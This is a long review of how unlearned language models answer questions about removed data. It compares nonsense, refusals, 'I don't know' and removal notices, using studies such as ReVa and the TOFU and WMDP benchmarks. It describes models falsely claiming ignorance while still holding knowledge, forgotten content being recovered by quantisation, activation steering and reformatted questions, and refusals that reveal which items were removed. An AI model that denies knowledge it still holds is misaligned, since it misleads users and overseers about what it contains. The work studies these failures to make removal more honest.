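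Even so, the classification reveals failures that the two scores don't reflect. Gradient ascent has the best memorisation score because it turned the replies into nonsense. NPO has the best fluency score, higher than the original model's, but its replies are wrong.

The type of output also varies between studies of the same method. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* rated 25.3% of NPO's replies as gibberish on one model and 12.8% on another. For gradient ascent with retain training, which Tan and colleagues label a substitute method, the figures were 84.1% and 94.1%. The studies used different models, forget sets and training settings, so it is hard to predict what a user will read from the method's name alone.

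### Is an obviously empty reply acceptable?

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that BLADE sometimes produces strings that aren't language, but defend this behavior. They argue that when the removed content is private, copyrighted or hazardous, a plausible wrong answer can be worse than an obviously uninformative one, because a reader may believe the wrong answer. They add that the nonsense comes from real uncertainty in the model, that replies to other questions remain coherent, and that a developer can easily convert the nonsense into a standard "I don't know".

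The argument has some force for Marta Ellingham's address, because a reply of "always always always always" won't send anyone to 8 Mill Road. There is also good evidence that the nonsense can be confined to questions about the forget set. On TOFU with a three-billion-parameter model, an automatic judge gave BLADE's replies to retain questions an average quality score of about 1.99 out of 2.

However, untargeted methods don't reliably produce harmless nonsense. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* removed a topic about Britney Spears and then asked about a well-known incident in her life. Two of the methods that only suppress the old answer produced invented scandals, one of them in the middle of rambling text. The paper calls such uncontrolled output ethically and legally unacceptable. The comparison did not include BLADE, but a developer who chooses nonsense because it can't mislead anyone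 has to check that the output is actually meaningless.

Users may also think the system is broken. Someone who asks for an address and gets a repeated word can't tell whether the information was deliberately removed or the model malfunctioned, and might reasonably stop trusting the model's good answers too. It is unclear how often this happens. The 14 people in the user study in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* judged whether replies were readable, but did not report what they would conclude about the system.

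The problem gets worse when another program reads the reply. A customer-service tool might copy the random tokens into a database field or use them as a search query. A model that repeats a word until it reaches its length limit also wastes time and computing power. A program can handle a refusal with a fixed form, but it needs a separate check to recognise nonsense. Unlearning may also damage answers to questions the model was not meant to forget. Yuan and colleagues show that a model trained with gradient ascent to forget invented authors correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then wrote "work" over and over.

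Converting nonsense to "I don't know" would solve part of this, and detecting nonsense seems feasible. In the same user study, the human verdict on gibberish differed from an automatic judge's in only 4 of 278 cases. But Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call the conversion straightforward without reporting a test of it. A filter would also say "I don't know" when the nonsense came from an ordinary malfunction, and anyone who runs their own copy of the model could remove it. A developer who installs such a filter has still chosen a target response, though the filter produces it instead of the model.

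Nonsense also reveals which questions the developer targeted, since the others still get normal answers. A membership test called PrivLeak measures a statistical version of this trace. Its ideal value is zero, where the forgotten examples look no different from text the model never trained on. On the three TOFU forget sets, BLADE scored 88.4, 50.5 and 56.5. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues concede that a high positive value nominally indicates excessive unlearning, but they read theirs as clean forgetting because the model still did well on retain questions. Doing well on those questions doesn't make the forgotten examples any less conspicuous.

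The defence of empty output also applies to the hazardous biology question, where the user should get nothing useful. It is weaker for the novel passage and the superseded guidance, where the user could get a useful reply.

### Five replies under four scores

The table below applies four common kinds of score to the five sample replies about Marta Ellingham. The results are constructed for illustration. The reference answer is the full sentence "Marta Ellingham lives at 12 Quarry Lane, Westbrook", because TOFU's answers are usually full sentences. Word overlap is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference's eight words that appear in the reply in the same order. The refusal detector searches for phrases such as "I won't" and "I don't know".

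| Reply | Word overlap (lower is better) | Reveals the old address? | Detected as a refusal? | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense output | 0.00 | No | No | No |
| Refusal | 0.00 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Admitted ignorance | 0.38 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Substitute | 0.50 | No | No | Yes |
| Removal notice | 0.13 | No | No | Yes |
| **Best** | Nonsense and refusal | All five tie | Refusal and admitted ignorance | All except nonsense |

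Word overlap penalises "I don't know where Marta Ellingham lives" for repeating her name. It gives the same 0.38 to "Her house is number 12 on Quarry Lane", which reveals the address. The score can also miss nonsense. Recall ignores extra words, so the Eiffel Tower reply got full marks despite its repeated "work".

A leak judge avoids these mistakes but can't distinguish between the five replies. The judge in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, for example, counts any incorrect answer as forgotten, so the paper also reports a separate gibberish rate. In a test that removed four topics from a Ministral model, gradient ascent with retain training left 6% of the facts recoverable, and the paper's own refusal method left 3%. But 94.1% of the replies after gradient ascent were gibberish, compared with none after the refusal method.

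The refusal detector accepts "I don't know" whether or not it is true, and the reply with the stranger's address scores as well on readability as the refusal. Choosing between the replies requires at least checking each one for leaks and readability, then deciding what the model should claim.

Researchers often combine several scores into one, which can hide the problem further. Yuan and colleagues introduced a measure of token diversity that detects repetition. They include it in their score for retain questions but leave it out of their score for forget questions because it has no right answer to compare with. Their forget score is one minus the average of several measures of similarity to the old answer or preference for it, so it doesn't penalize repetitive nonsense.

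BLADE's combined score on TOFU is the harmonic mean of performance on retained material, one minus the old answer's probability, and one minus the reply's word overlap with the old answer. With 1% of the data to forget, BLADE scores 0.81 and the retrained reference scores 0.66. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call the retrained model an upper bound, but it scores lower here because its guesses share words with the old answers. Neither the combined score nor their automatic judge measures the quality of replies to forget questions. The judge checks those replies only for leakage and rates quality only on retain questions.

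### What multiple-choice questions hide

Evaluators usually score WMDP's questions on hazardous knowledge by taking whichever letter from A to D the model scores highest as its answer. This always produces a letter, even when the model would never have written one. To see what this scoring misses, Fan and colleagues unlearned the biology part of WMDP from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with each of their twelve methods and added tests in which the model has to write its answer.

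After unlearning, the NPO and RMU models scored almost the same on multiple choice, at 28% and 27%, where guessing would give 25%. Both picked the same wrong letter on a sample question about the risks of obtaining virus particles. When they had to write an answer to the same question, the NPO model produced "@nate" several times in a row, and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

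The models' internal scores explain the difference. NPO had pushed the scores of all four letters to nearly the same value, close to zero, and given much higher scores to meaningless tokens, which the multiple-choice test doesn't measure. RMU had kept scores in the normal range but changed their order.

Multiple choice has the opposite effect on refusal training. The three refusal methods did clearly worse on it than the others, and Fan and colleagues think this is a main reason researchers seldom use them. One likely reason for their low scores is that a model can learn to decline in words while still giving the correct letter the highest score. The three methods differed much more from one another on written answers, where DPO did best of the three.

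The test with written answers, Open-QA, also counts nonsense as forgetting. A second model checks whether each reply implies the correct answer, and the score is the share of replies that do. "@nate" doesn't imply the correct answer, so it counts as forgotten. NPO and its relatives therefore got the best forgetting scores on this test, as they did on multiple choice. Open-QA is also less open than its name suggests, because the prompt lists the four options and includes two examples of how to state a choice.

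The harm from nonsense output appears when the model has to write about other things. Fan and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. NPO scored far below RMU on these, although the two had similar averages on three general multiple-choice tests. (On MMLU, the best known of the three, NPO scored 46% and RMU 60%.) DPO scored close to the original model on the written tests. Averaged over all measures, methods like RMU did best, refusal training came next, and NPO and similar methods came last.

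A damaged model can also look secure. Models treated with NPO and similar methods generally withstood jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a restriction, better than models treated with RMU and similar methods. Fan and colleagues suggest that the NPO group reveals less because those models have partly lost the ability to write.

Another experiment shows two ways a low forget score can mislead. Fan and colleagues took models that had unlearned a series of books from the MUSE benchmark and rounded their parameters to 4 bits, a common way to make models smaller. The NPO model's score for knowledge of the forgotten books rose from 2.10 to 30.30, so it had still contained much of their content. The RMU model's score fell from 24.44 to 8.16, but this isn't good evidence of better forgetting, because its score for the material it was supposed to keep also fell, from 59.55 to 25.84.

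## Refusing to answer, and what a refusal gives away

A refusal avoids the main faults of nonsense output, because the user can understand it and the developer chooses it in advance. It also leaves open whether the model could answer.

### Three replies that make different claims

A reply is a refusal if it withholds the requested content and states that the model will not provide it. The statement alone is not enough, because a model can say it refuses and then provide the content anyway. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how 16 language models respond to harmful requests and classified each reply by what it provided rather than what it announced.

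An admission of ignorance is true only if the model lacks the information, and a removal notice is true only if somebody removed it. Whether either is true for Marta Ellingham's address depends on what happened to the address.

| What happened to the address | "I won't give out her address." | "I don't know her address." | "The developer has removed her address from the model." |
|---|---|---|---|
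| It is still in the parameters, and the model only learned to withhold it | True | False | False |
| The developer really removed it | True | True | True |
| The model never saw it | True | True | False |

The refusal is true in every row, which makes it the safest choice for a developer who doesn't know how well the removal worked. It is also the least informative, since the user can't tell which row applies. "I won't tell you" usually suggests that the speaker could, so a refusal can mislead if the address is gone. The developer can prevent this by having the model add that it gives the same reply whether or not it has the information.

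Existing classifications separate some of these claims. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not, and counts questions about events after the model's training data ends as "cannot". Li and colleagues sort replies by the reason given: no reason, a lack of ability, the system's own rules, or something wrong with the request. "I don't know" belongs under lack of ability, which includes gaps in knowledge. A removal notice has no category of its own and would probably fall under the system's rules, with "my guidelines don't allow that", which makes no claim about what the model contains.

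Research on unlearning tends to pool the claims again. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* trains its models to prefer replies from a pool that the paper labels "I Don't Know" refusal templates. It prints 22 of the 100, and they make at least four kinds of claim:

- Uncertainty: "I'm not sure."
- Ignorance: "I apologize, but I don't know that."
- Inability, with no reason: "I'm unable to provide an answer to that."
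- Training history: "That hasn't been included in my training data."

None of the 22 printed "refusal templates" is a refusal in the strict sense, because none states that the model will not answer. None mentions a removal either. The claim that the model was not trained on the facts is false however well the unlearning works, because the researchers had just trained it on them. It would be true only of a model retrained without them. Training draws the replies at random from the pool so that the model doesn't learn a single stock phrase, and it therefore rewards true and false claims alike.

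### The case for refusing

Refusing has three advantages: the model can be honest even if it still has the knowledge, it can tell the user where the limit is, and it can offer a legitimate alternative.

Honesty matters because the knowledge often remains. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* recovered about 50% of the supposedly unlearned knowledge from one model and 90% from another by adjusting the models' internal activations as they ran. "I won't answer that" would have been a true reply to questions about that knowledge, unlike "I don't know." But it stays true only if the model still refuses when someone asks in a different way.

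Users can learn from a refusal where the limit lies only if it gives a reason, and many refusals don't. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and 77% of the replies did not comply. Of those, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. In earlier user studies that they cite, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained something or pointed elsewhere.

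Refusing on ethical grounds does mark a limit, but it also implies that the person asking is doing something wrong. That may suit the hazardous biology question, but it is unfair to an old friend of Marta Ellingham's who wants to send her a birthday card. Citing a rule, such as "I don't give out private people's addresses", would be more accurate in her friend's case. The percentages come entirely from harmful prompts, so models may give different reasons for refusing when an ordinary request involves unlearned material. Li and colleagues also classified the replies without asking users how they felt about them.

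In the same study, 55% of the non-compliant replies offered help with something else, and 39% provided a substitute such as safer information. The automatic judge agreed with human coders on whether a reply provided a substitute in only 83% of test cases, and nobody rated how useful the alternatives were. Ju and colleagues trained their model to decline and offer to talk about something else, but not to provide a substitute.

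How much an alternative helps depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks for the next passage of a novel may be happy with a plot summary or a suggestion to borrow the book. With the superseded guidance, a patient needs the alternative, because hearing only that the model won't repeat the old advice doesn't tell them what to do.

### Refusals that depend on the format of the question

Most refusal training uses questions paired with refusals. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested whether the effect carries over when someone asks for the same facts in another format. They used 200 famous people as targets and trained a Llama 3 model and a Mistral model to respond to questions about them with replies such as "I don't know", which they too call refusals. Then they measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer in four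 formats:

- an ordinary question, such as when Stephen King was born
- a sentence with a blank to fill in
- a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a letter
- a question that the model has to answer one character at a time

On Llama 3, the average probability of the right answer to an ordinary question fell from 46.06% to 19.29%, a relative fall of 58.12%. On multiple-choice questions, it fell only from 71.48% to 67.43%. The table gives the relative falls for facts the model should forget and facts it should keep.

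| Format | Llama 3, forget | Llama 3, keep | Mistral, forget | Mistral, keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 58.12% | 48.11% | 33.13% | 13.49% |
| Fill in the blank | 34.03% | 29.11% | 24.48% | 35.37% |
| Multiple choice | 5.67% | 5.29% | 11.41% | 12.19% |
| One character at a time | 19.23% | 13.91% | rose 3.21% | rose 7.43% |

The "keep" columns make it doubtful that the models learned much about the 200 people in particular. The "forget" columns alone suggest only that forgetting weakens as the format moves away from the training examples. On multiple choice, the probabilities for facts to keep fell about as much as those for facts to forget, on both models. On Mistral's fill-in-the-blank questions, the probabilities for facts to keep fell further than those for facts to forget. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to the question format instead of recognising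 which knowledge to withhold. Refusal training also hardly affected scores on two general multiple-choice tests but clearly lowered them on one with open questions, which fits that suspicion.

Refusal training isn't the only unlearning method whose effect depends on the question's format. Gradient ascent on running text cut the probability on Llama 3 by 48.95% for fill-in-the-blank questions but only 20.03% for multiple choice. On Mistral, the cut for multiple choice was 3.04%, less than with refusal training. According to Ye and colleagues, this is because training that suppresses the token "1947" doesn't suppress the token "A", even when "A" stands for 1947.

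These figures measure the probability of the right answer, not how often a model refuses. The average probability could be low because a model declines most questions or because it gives wrong answers without declining. The multiple-choice result is still hard to reconcile with a promise that the model won't answer, because the right letter remained about as likely as before.

Refusals learned in one language can also fail to carry over to another. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* taught a Qwen model facts about invented authors in German and then trained it, in English, to say it didn't know them. The share of correct replies to German questions fell from 90% to 49%. It fell by only 3 points when the refusal training was in Chinese, and by 86 points when it was in German.

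If a model refuses to say where Marta Ellingham lives but completes "Marta Ellingham's home address is" with "12 Quarry Lane", the refusal hasn't protected her address. The developer has to either train and test refusals across formats and languages or promise less protection.

### When a refusal marks the forgotten item

If a model refuses only when someone asks about a forgotten item, the refusal reveals that the item was forgotten, and better coverage doesn't fix this. Suppose the model guesses or says "I don't know" when asked for other private people's addresses, but refuses when asked for Marta Ellingham's. Anyone who notices the difference learns that somebody wanted her address removed.

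Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, found that such refusals can reveal which items a developer removed, even when the model no longer gives the answers. They distinguish this "target leakage" from "content leakage", in which the model still gives the forgotten answer, and preventing one doesn't prevent the other.

Target leakage may do little harm when the target is a home address. In other cases, the removal itself is secret. Au and colleagues imagine a clinical assistant whose developer has suppressed the link between a patient and HIV treatment. An unusual refusal to discuss that patient and that treatment would reveal the link.

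How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the model refuses other questions. Let $\pi$ be the share of people on the removal list, $a$ the probability that the model refuses when asked about someone on the list, and $b$ the probability that it refuses when asked about someone else. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person is on the list, given a refusal, is

$$P(\text{listed} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b}$$

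As an illustration, suppose that one person in a thousand is on the list and that the model always refuses for them.

| How often the model refuses for people not on the list | Chance that a refusal concerns someone on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| Always | 0.1% |

When a model rarely refuses for anyone who isn't on the list, a refusal nearly confirms that the person is on it. Refusing for everyone reveals nothing, because the chance that a given person is on the list stays the same as before anyone asked. Over-refusal increases with each step down the table. Even if a model wrongly refuses for one person in ten, a refused person is ten times as likely as average to be on the list.

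Au and colleagues describe the same tension. A narrow refusal can directly reveal its target, while a broad one damages answers the model should keep and may still leave a detectable boundary around the affected area. They also doubt that varying the wording of refusals would be enough to hide the target.

### Behavioural indistinguishability

The proposed remedy is behavioural indistinguishability, which means that an outside observer should not be able to tell reliably from the model's replies whether a question falls inside the forgotten region. In the formula, this requires $a = b$, and the same must hold for every other kind of reply, including guesses and statements of ignorance.

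Behavioural indistinguishability resembles retraining equivalence, but it compares one model's responses to forgotten and ordinary questions rather than two models' responses to the same questions. A retrained model can therefore satisfy retraining equivalence exactly and still fail behavioural indistinguishability. For example, if a developer removed every trace of a famous politician from the training data and retrained, the model's ignorance would look strange to anyone who asked about the politician. Developers can realistically conceal unlearning only when nobody expects the model to know the removed facts.

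Au and colleagues set this as a goal and leave others to build and test a defence that meets it. Models currently fail even to hide that any unlearning took place, which is a weaker form of concealment. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell original models from unlearned ones by their outputs. They report over 90% accuracy even on questions unrelated to the forgotten material. For models unlearned with RMU, classifiers that used internal activations did considerably better than those that used only text.

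Chen and colleagues tested NPO and RMU, neither of which trains a model to refuse, so their result doesn't show how easily refusal training can be detected. Their result is also about detecting whether a developer removed anything, not identifying what was removed. A provider that publicly accepts removal requests has already disclosed that it removes information.

Indistinguishability also makes it harder to tell users the truth. A specific removal notice is true only of removed items, so giving one reveals the removal that the standard is meant to hide. Under this standard, someone who asks about a removed item can't find out whether the answer is missing because of a legal request, because of a company policy, or because the model never learned it. If the model usually outputs a guess when it lacks an address, it must do the same for Marta Ellingham's, which brings back the risk to the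 household at 8 Mill Road.

### How search engines, web servers and agencies handle the same choice

Search engines have faced this problem since 13 May 2014, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask them to remove certain results from searches for their name. Google explains in *How are you implementing the recent Court of Justice of the European Union...* that users in Europe may see a notice that data protection law may have affected the results. Google shows the notice for most names, whether or not it has removed anything.

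Google first considered marking actual removals, as it does for links to pirated content. According to a press report quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Show A Right To Be Forgotten Removal Notice*, regulators objected that this would reveal that some individuals had wanted information about them suppressed. So Google settled on a blanket notice, "Some results may have been removed under data protection law in Europe", which it automatically adds to searches that appear to be for a name. The word "may" keeps the notice true for people who never requested a removal.

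The drawback is that users can no longer tell from the notice whether results are missing, as Search Engine Land's *Why Everyone In The EU May Look Like They’ve Made A "Right To Be Forgotten" Request In Google* points out. In the formula, showing the notice for every name leaves the probability of a removal at $\pi$.

Google gives other people more information through separate channels. According to Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs*, it emails its decision to the person who made the request and publishes statistics and anonymised examples. Where possible, it also notifies the owner of the affected website, without including personal data about the requester. These notices to website owners used to name the affected pages, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* reports that Google stopped naming them after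 a decision by Sweden's data protection authority that took effect in December 2023.

Google's removals are also deliberately narrow. If John Smith succeeds in delisting an article about his trip to Paris, the article disappears from searches for his name but still appears in searches for "trip to Paris". Google limits the removal this way because the request concerns what people find when they look up John Smith. Unlearning researchers would call the same result a failure to generalise.

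Web servers can take the opposite approach by using the HTTP status code 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", to disclose that they are withholding something because of a legal demand. A plain 404, "Not Found", gives no such reason. Disclosing the restriction makes sense when the visitor has an interest in knowing about it and its existence isn't private. A model could do the same with the novel passage. The user has just pasted in a page of the book, so a notice that copyright prevents the model from continuing it exposes nobody.

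Government agencies sometimes reply that they can neither confirm nor deny that a record exists, because confirming it would itself disclose something, such as that a person is under investigation. This only works if the agency gives the same reply when there is no record. If it says "we have no records" whenever that is true, people will soon learn that "we can neither confirm nor deny" means a record exists.

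| Practice | What the person asking learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google's notice on name searches | That the law may have affected the results | Whether it did for this name |
| HTTP 451 | That a legal demand blocks this item | Possibly the content alone |
| "Neither confirm nor deny" | That the agency won't discuss the matter | Whether a record exists |

### Whether a model could give a uniform notice

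A uniform notice for a language model might read "Some information about private people may have been removed from this model". The interface could add it below every reply about a named person, much as Google adds its notice to name searches. This would require detecting names but no further training. People who run their own copy of the model wouldn't see the notice.

Training the model itself to produce the notice is harder. The training examples would have to include many people who never asked for a removal, or the notice would become another way to identify those who did. Ye and colleagues tested refusals, not notices, but their results suggest that a model trained to give the notice in response to questions might omit it when someone uses another format. People could also stop reading the notice if it appears everywhere, as they do with most standard warnings.

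However, the main difficulty is that the notice doesn't hide the missing answer. A user who sees nine links on a Google search page can't tell that there used to be ten, but a model usually gives only one answer. If it follows the notice with an address for most people but not for Marta Ellingham, her entry stands out as much as it would without the notice.

The model's answers have to follow a uniform policy. If the model declines to give the home address of any private person, "I don't give out private people's home addresses" is true for everyone, states the limit, and reveals nothing about who asked for a removal. Users can't get the addresses of people who wouldn't have minded, but the developer doesn't have to keep a list of forgotten names in the model or in a filter. A notice given only for those names would need such a list to recognise them, and the list could leak.

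A category refusal needs a suitable category. Home addresses work because most users would understand the category and few would miss the answers. But Au and colleagues also imagine a legal assistant that must not reveal one company's planned purchase of another. To hide that deal behind a uniform refusal, the assistant would have to decline every question about whether one company plans to buy another, even when the deal is already in the newspapers.

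## Saying "I don't know", and when it is true

Unlike a refusal, "I don't know" is a claim that the model lacks the information, and that claim can be false. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" when asked where Marta Ellingham lives, but its parameters still hold "12 Quarry Lane". The reply protects her for the moment, because a stranger who asks for the address doesn't get it. But she and the developer may both take the reply as evidence that the address is gone, and stop checking whether it can be extracted some other way.

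### Honesty as self-knowledge and self-expression

Researchers usually divide a language model's honesty into two abilities, self-knowledge and self-expression. Self-knowledge is the ability to recognise what one knows and what one doesn't. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) defines self-expression as the ability to express one's knowledge faithfully, whether it came from training or from the text of the conversation. A model that states a fact when a question is worded one way and denies it when the wording changes has a problem with self-expression.

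*BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark for honesty, scores self-knowledge with a simple rate:

$$\frac{N_{\text{known and answered correctly}} + N_{\text{unknown and answered "I don't know"}}}{N}$$

For example, suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. It gives 54 of them correctly and says "I don't know" to 10 of the other 40 questions, so its rate of honest replies is (54 + 10)/100, or 0.64. A developer then removes 20 of the facts it gave correctly. If the model guesses wrongly on those 20 questions, its rate falls to 0.44, but if it says "I don't know" to all 20, the rate stays at 0.64. Unlearning a fact therefore changes the honest reply to "I don't know", and the model also has to stop answering as if it still knew the fact.

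To calculate the rate, we have to decide which facts the model knows. *BeHonest* estimates this by sampling several answers to each question. That estimate becomes unreliable after refusal training. A model that always answers a question with "I don't know" would count as not knowing the answer, so it would be scored as honest even if the answer was still in its parameters.

Gu and colleagues adapted the two abilities to unlearning. On the retain set, an honestly unlearned model should be as useful and as honest as before. On the forget set, it should really have lost the knowledge, acknowledge this, and keep to that position. They call a reply about forgotten material dishonest if the model does any of the following:

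- It confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge.
- It makes up an explanation or a substitute.
- It declines or expresses uncertainty, then abandons that position when someone rephrases the question or gently presses the point.

They apply the third criterion only to factual or high-risk questions, because varied replies to a creative request do no harm. The first criterion does not fit the definition of honesty well. If a model gives an address it was supposed to unlearn, the unlearning has failed, but the reply is honest because it matches what the model still holds. The second criterion rules out every substitute answer, on the grounds that a made-up fact misleads users more than open uncertainty does.

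### The one false combination

Of the four combinations of reply and knowledge, only one produces a false statement.

| | The knowledge is gone | The knowledge is still there |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | True | False |
| "I won't answer." | True | True |

Gu and colleagues use the term "masked knowledge" for knowledge that a model declines to give, or denies having, in the format it was trained on but can still show in another. A developer who trains a model to reply "I don't know" without removing the knowledge masks it in this way, and the reply is false.

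The columns also overlap. After unlearning, a model might pick the right address from a list of four half of the time, or give it only when asked in German. "I don't know" would then be partly true. How true depends on which ways of asking count, and most of the disagreement about the evidence below is about that.

### Nine methods and a second question

Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on the biology part of WMDP, using two open models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama 3 8B. Five of the methods, including NPO, reduce likelihood. Three others, including RMU, scramble representations, and the last, IDK+AP, trains the model on refusals.

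They first measured the rejection rate, which is the share of forget questions the model declines when it has to write its own reply. They gave each model about 1,200 questions, with and without a reminder to decline if unsure, and searched the replies for phrases such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer". The rate therefore counts refusals and admissions of ignorance together. They checked the search by having a language model classify 4,000 of the replies. The model classified 87.6% of the replies flagged by the search as rejections, and the search had flagged 90.6% of all the replies the model classified that way.

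Next came a follow-up to each rejected question: "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model had to answer yes or no. Gu and colleagues treated "Yes" or a fresh refusal as keeping to the position, and multiplied the share that did so by the rejection rate:

$$\text{rejected in both rounds} = \text{rejection rate} \times \text{share that held}$$

The table gives their results for Zephyr. BLUR is an extension of RMU that puts more weight on protecting retained knowledge, and ME+GD is the entropy maximization method with retain training. "IDK tuning" means a short run of IDK+AP training, and ReVa is the method Gu and colleagues propose. The last column follows from the other two.

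| Model | Rejected at first | Rejected in both rounds | Share that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 3.10% | 87% |
| RMU, then IDK tuning | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

RMU removes the model's ability to pick the right answers, so "I don't know" would usually be true. Yet the model gives that answer even less often than the original, which could answer many of the questions. Removing knowledge evidently doesn't make a model report the loss. In an earlier, 2025 version of the study, Gu and colleagues tested eight methods without ReVa and still judged RMU the closest to honest unlearning, mainly because the others damaged the model or left the knowledge in place.

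IDK tuning after RMU raises the rejection rate to 63.41%, but fewer than half of those rejections hold when the user asks again. Gu and colleagues conclude that this training mostly teaches the model to produce a phrase in response to certain trigger patterns. ReVa produces slightly fewer rejections at first, but many more of its rejections hold when the user repeats the question.

However, the second question is a weak test. A model that tends to agree with the user will answer "Yes" and get full marks, whatever information it retains. An answer such as "I'm not sure" counts as giving up the position, although a cautious model might well give it. The question also doesn't prompt the model for the forgotten answer, so it can't show whether the model would reveal that answer under pressure. These problems make the 98% for BLUR with ReVa hard to interpret without reading the replies.

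### Declining in words and answering by letter

The clearest example of masked knowledge comes from IDK+AP. A second model (the paper labels it Llama 3 in one place and Qwen 3 in another) got 71.09% of the multiple-choice questions right before IDK+AP and 70.70% after, where guessing would give 25%. The training therefore barely affected its ability to pick the correct answer. After training, the model declined 15.01% of the written questions, but it maintained only 35.46% of those rejections in the second round.

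It is harder to say whether the model's written replies were false. Gu and colleagues trained it on questions paired with ten fixed replies. They print two of these, "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism" and a similar sentence about being unable to discuss the topic, and neither mentions what the model knows. The paper concludes that such training produces "false rejections", but that applies fully only to replies that claim ignorance, and the rejection rate doesn't distinguish those from other refusals.

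The next test uses multiple-choice questions to check whether a model chooses "I don't know" because of its meaning. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" to each question as a fifth option, E, and measured how often each model chose it. Then they replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California". A model that chose E because it lacked the answer should stop choosing E after the change.

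The model trained with NPO chose option E on 71.01% of the questions when it read "I don't know" and on 71.12% when it was the sentence about California. With SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, the figures were 57.17% and 57.23%. Both methods lower the scores of the letters A to D, so the model tends to choose E whatever it contains. When Gu and colleagues placed the extra option at random among the five positions, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing.

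Refusal training didn't pass this test either. With random positions, the IDK+AP model chose "I don't know" on 22.36% of the questions and an irrelevant remark about the weather on 19.61%. The original model had the largest gap between the two, at 9.87% and 3.69%. For all five unlearned models in that comparison, the two rates were within three percentage points of each other.

Honest unlearning also requires the model to stay useful on everything else, and the methods differ widely in how well they achieve this. Before unlearning, Zephyr answered 1,591 questions correctly in a test of general knowledge. It answered 53 correctly after NPO, 1,502 after IDK+AP, and 1,597 after RMU. IDK+AP also cut the share of replies that followed instructions from 99% to 26.6%. A model that can no longer follow instructions may decline to answer for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

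### How ReVa works

ReVa, short for refusal-vector alignment, tries to give the model the internal state it has when it admits ignorance. It has three stages:

1. The developer applies RMU, so that the knowledge is already disrupted.
2. The developer gives this model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith, with an instruction to admit ignorance. The developer records the model's activations just before each reply begins and averages them into one vector $\mathbf{r}$ per layer.
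3. The developer trains the model on the forget texts until they produce activations close to $\mathbf{r}$ at a chosen layer.

The forget loss is the RMU loss with $\mathbf{r}$ in place of the random vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M_\theta(t;x) - c\,\mathbf{r}\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $L(x)$ is the number of tokens in the text and $M_\theta(t;x)$ is the activation at token $t$. A heavily weighted retain loss protects other text, and training changes only one group of parameters in each affected layer. The whole run took about 6 minutes on two GPUs, compared with 211 minutes for IDK+AP.

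At layer 18, which worked best, multiple-choice accuracy was 30.56%, compared with 64.70% for the original model. General knowledge was unaffected, at 1,592 correct answers. The model also resisted misleading examples better. Gu and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, all with the answer A, and measured how much of its accuracy the model kept. This score was 53.37 for the original model and 71.37 with ReVa.

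The first stage is essential. When Gu and colleagues skipped RMU, accuracy stayed at 64.73% and the model rejected only 2.43% of the questions. They call this superficial refusal, although the model rarely refused. ReVa didn't hide intact knowledge in this setup, so the developer has to damage the knowledge first.

The effect weakens in longer conversations. In a separate test with five rounds of rephrased questions, the rejection rate fell from 63.98% to 51.52%, 41.20%, 31.78% and 25.49%. The rate doesn't show whether the other replies were right, wrong or meaningless. That difference is crucial for hazardous biology, because a correct answer in round five leaks dangerous information, which is much worse than the nuisance of a wrong guess.

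ReVa hardly helps on multiple choice. The model chose "I don't know" 7.18% of the time according to one table in the paper and 3.18% according to another, and it chose the irrelevant sentence 3.50% of the time. When the prompt showed the model its earlier choice and asked it to reconsider, it repeated that choice in 36.39% of cases, compared with 86.50% for the original model. Gu and colleagues acknowledge the weakness on multiple choice, and also that they used only WMDP and didn't study relearning attacks, in which a little further training brings the knowledge back.

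### Stable replies and lost knowledge

A model can decline consistently and still retain the answer, since refusal training could in principle make "I don't know" as stable as desired. Gu and colleagues accept this, and call stable refusal necessary but not sufficient for honest unlearning. They pair it with multiple-choice accuracy, so a model with stable rejections and 70% accuracy would fail. They say they are measuring what an ordinary user meets after a few repeated questions. Security tests instead measure whether a determined attacker can extract the knowledge at least once.

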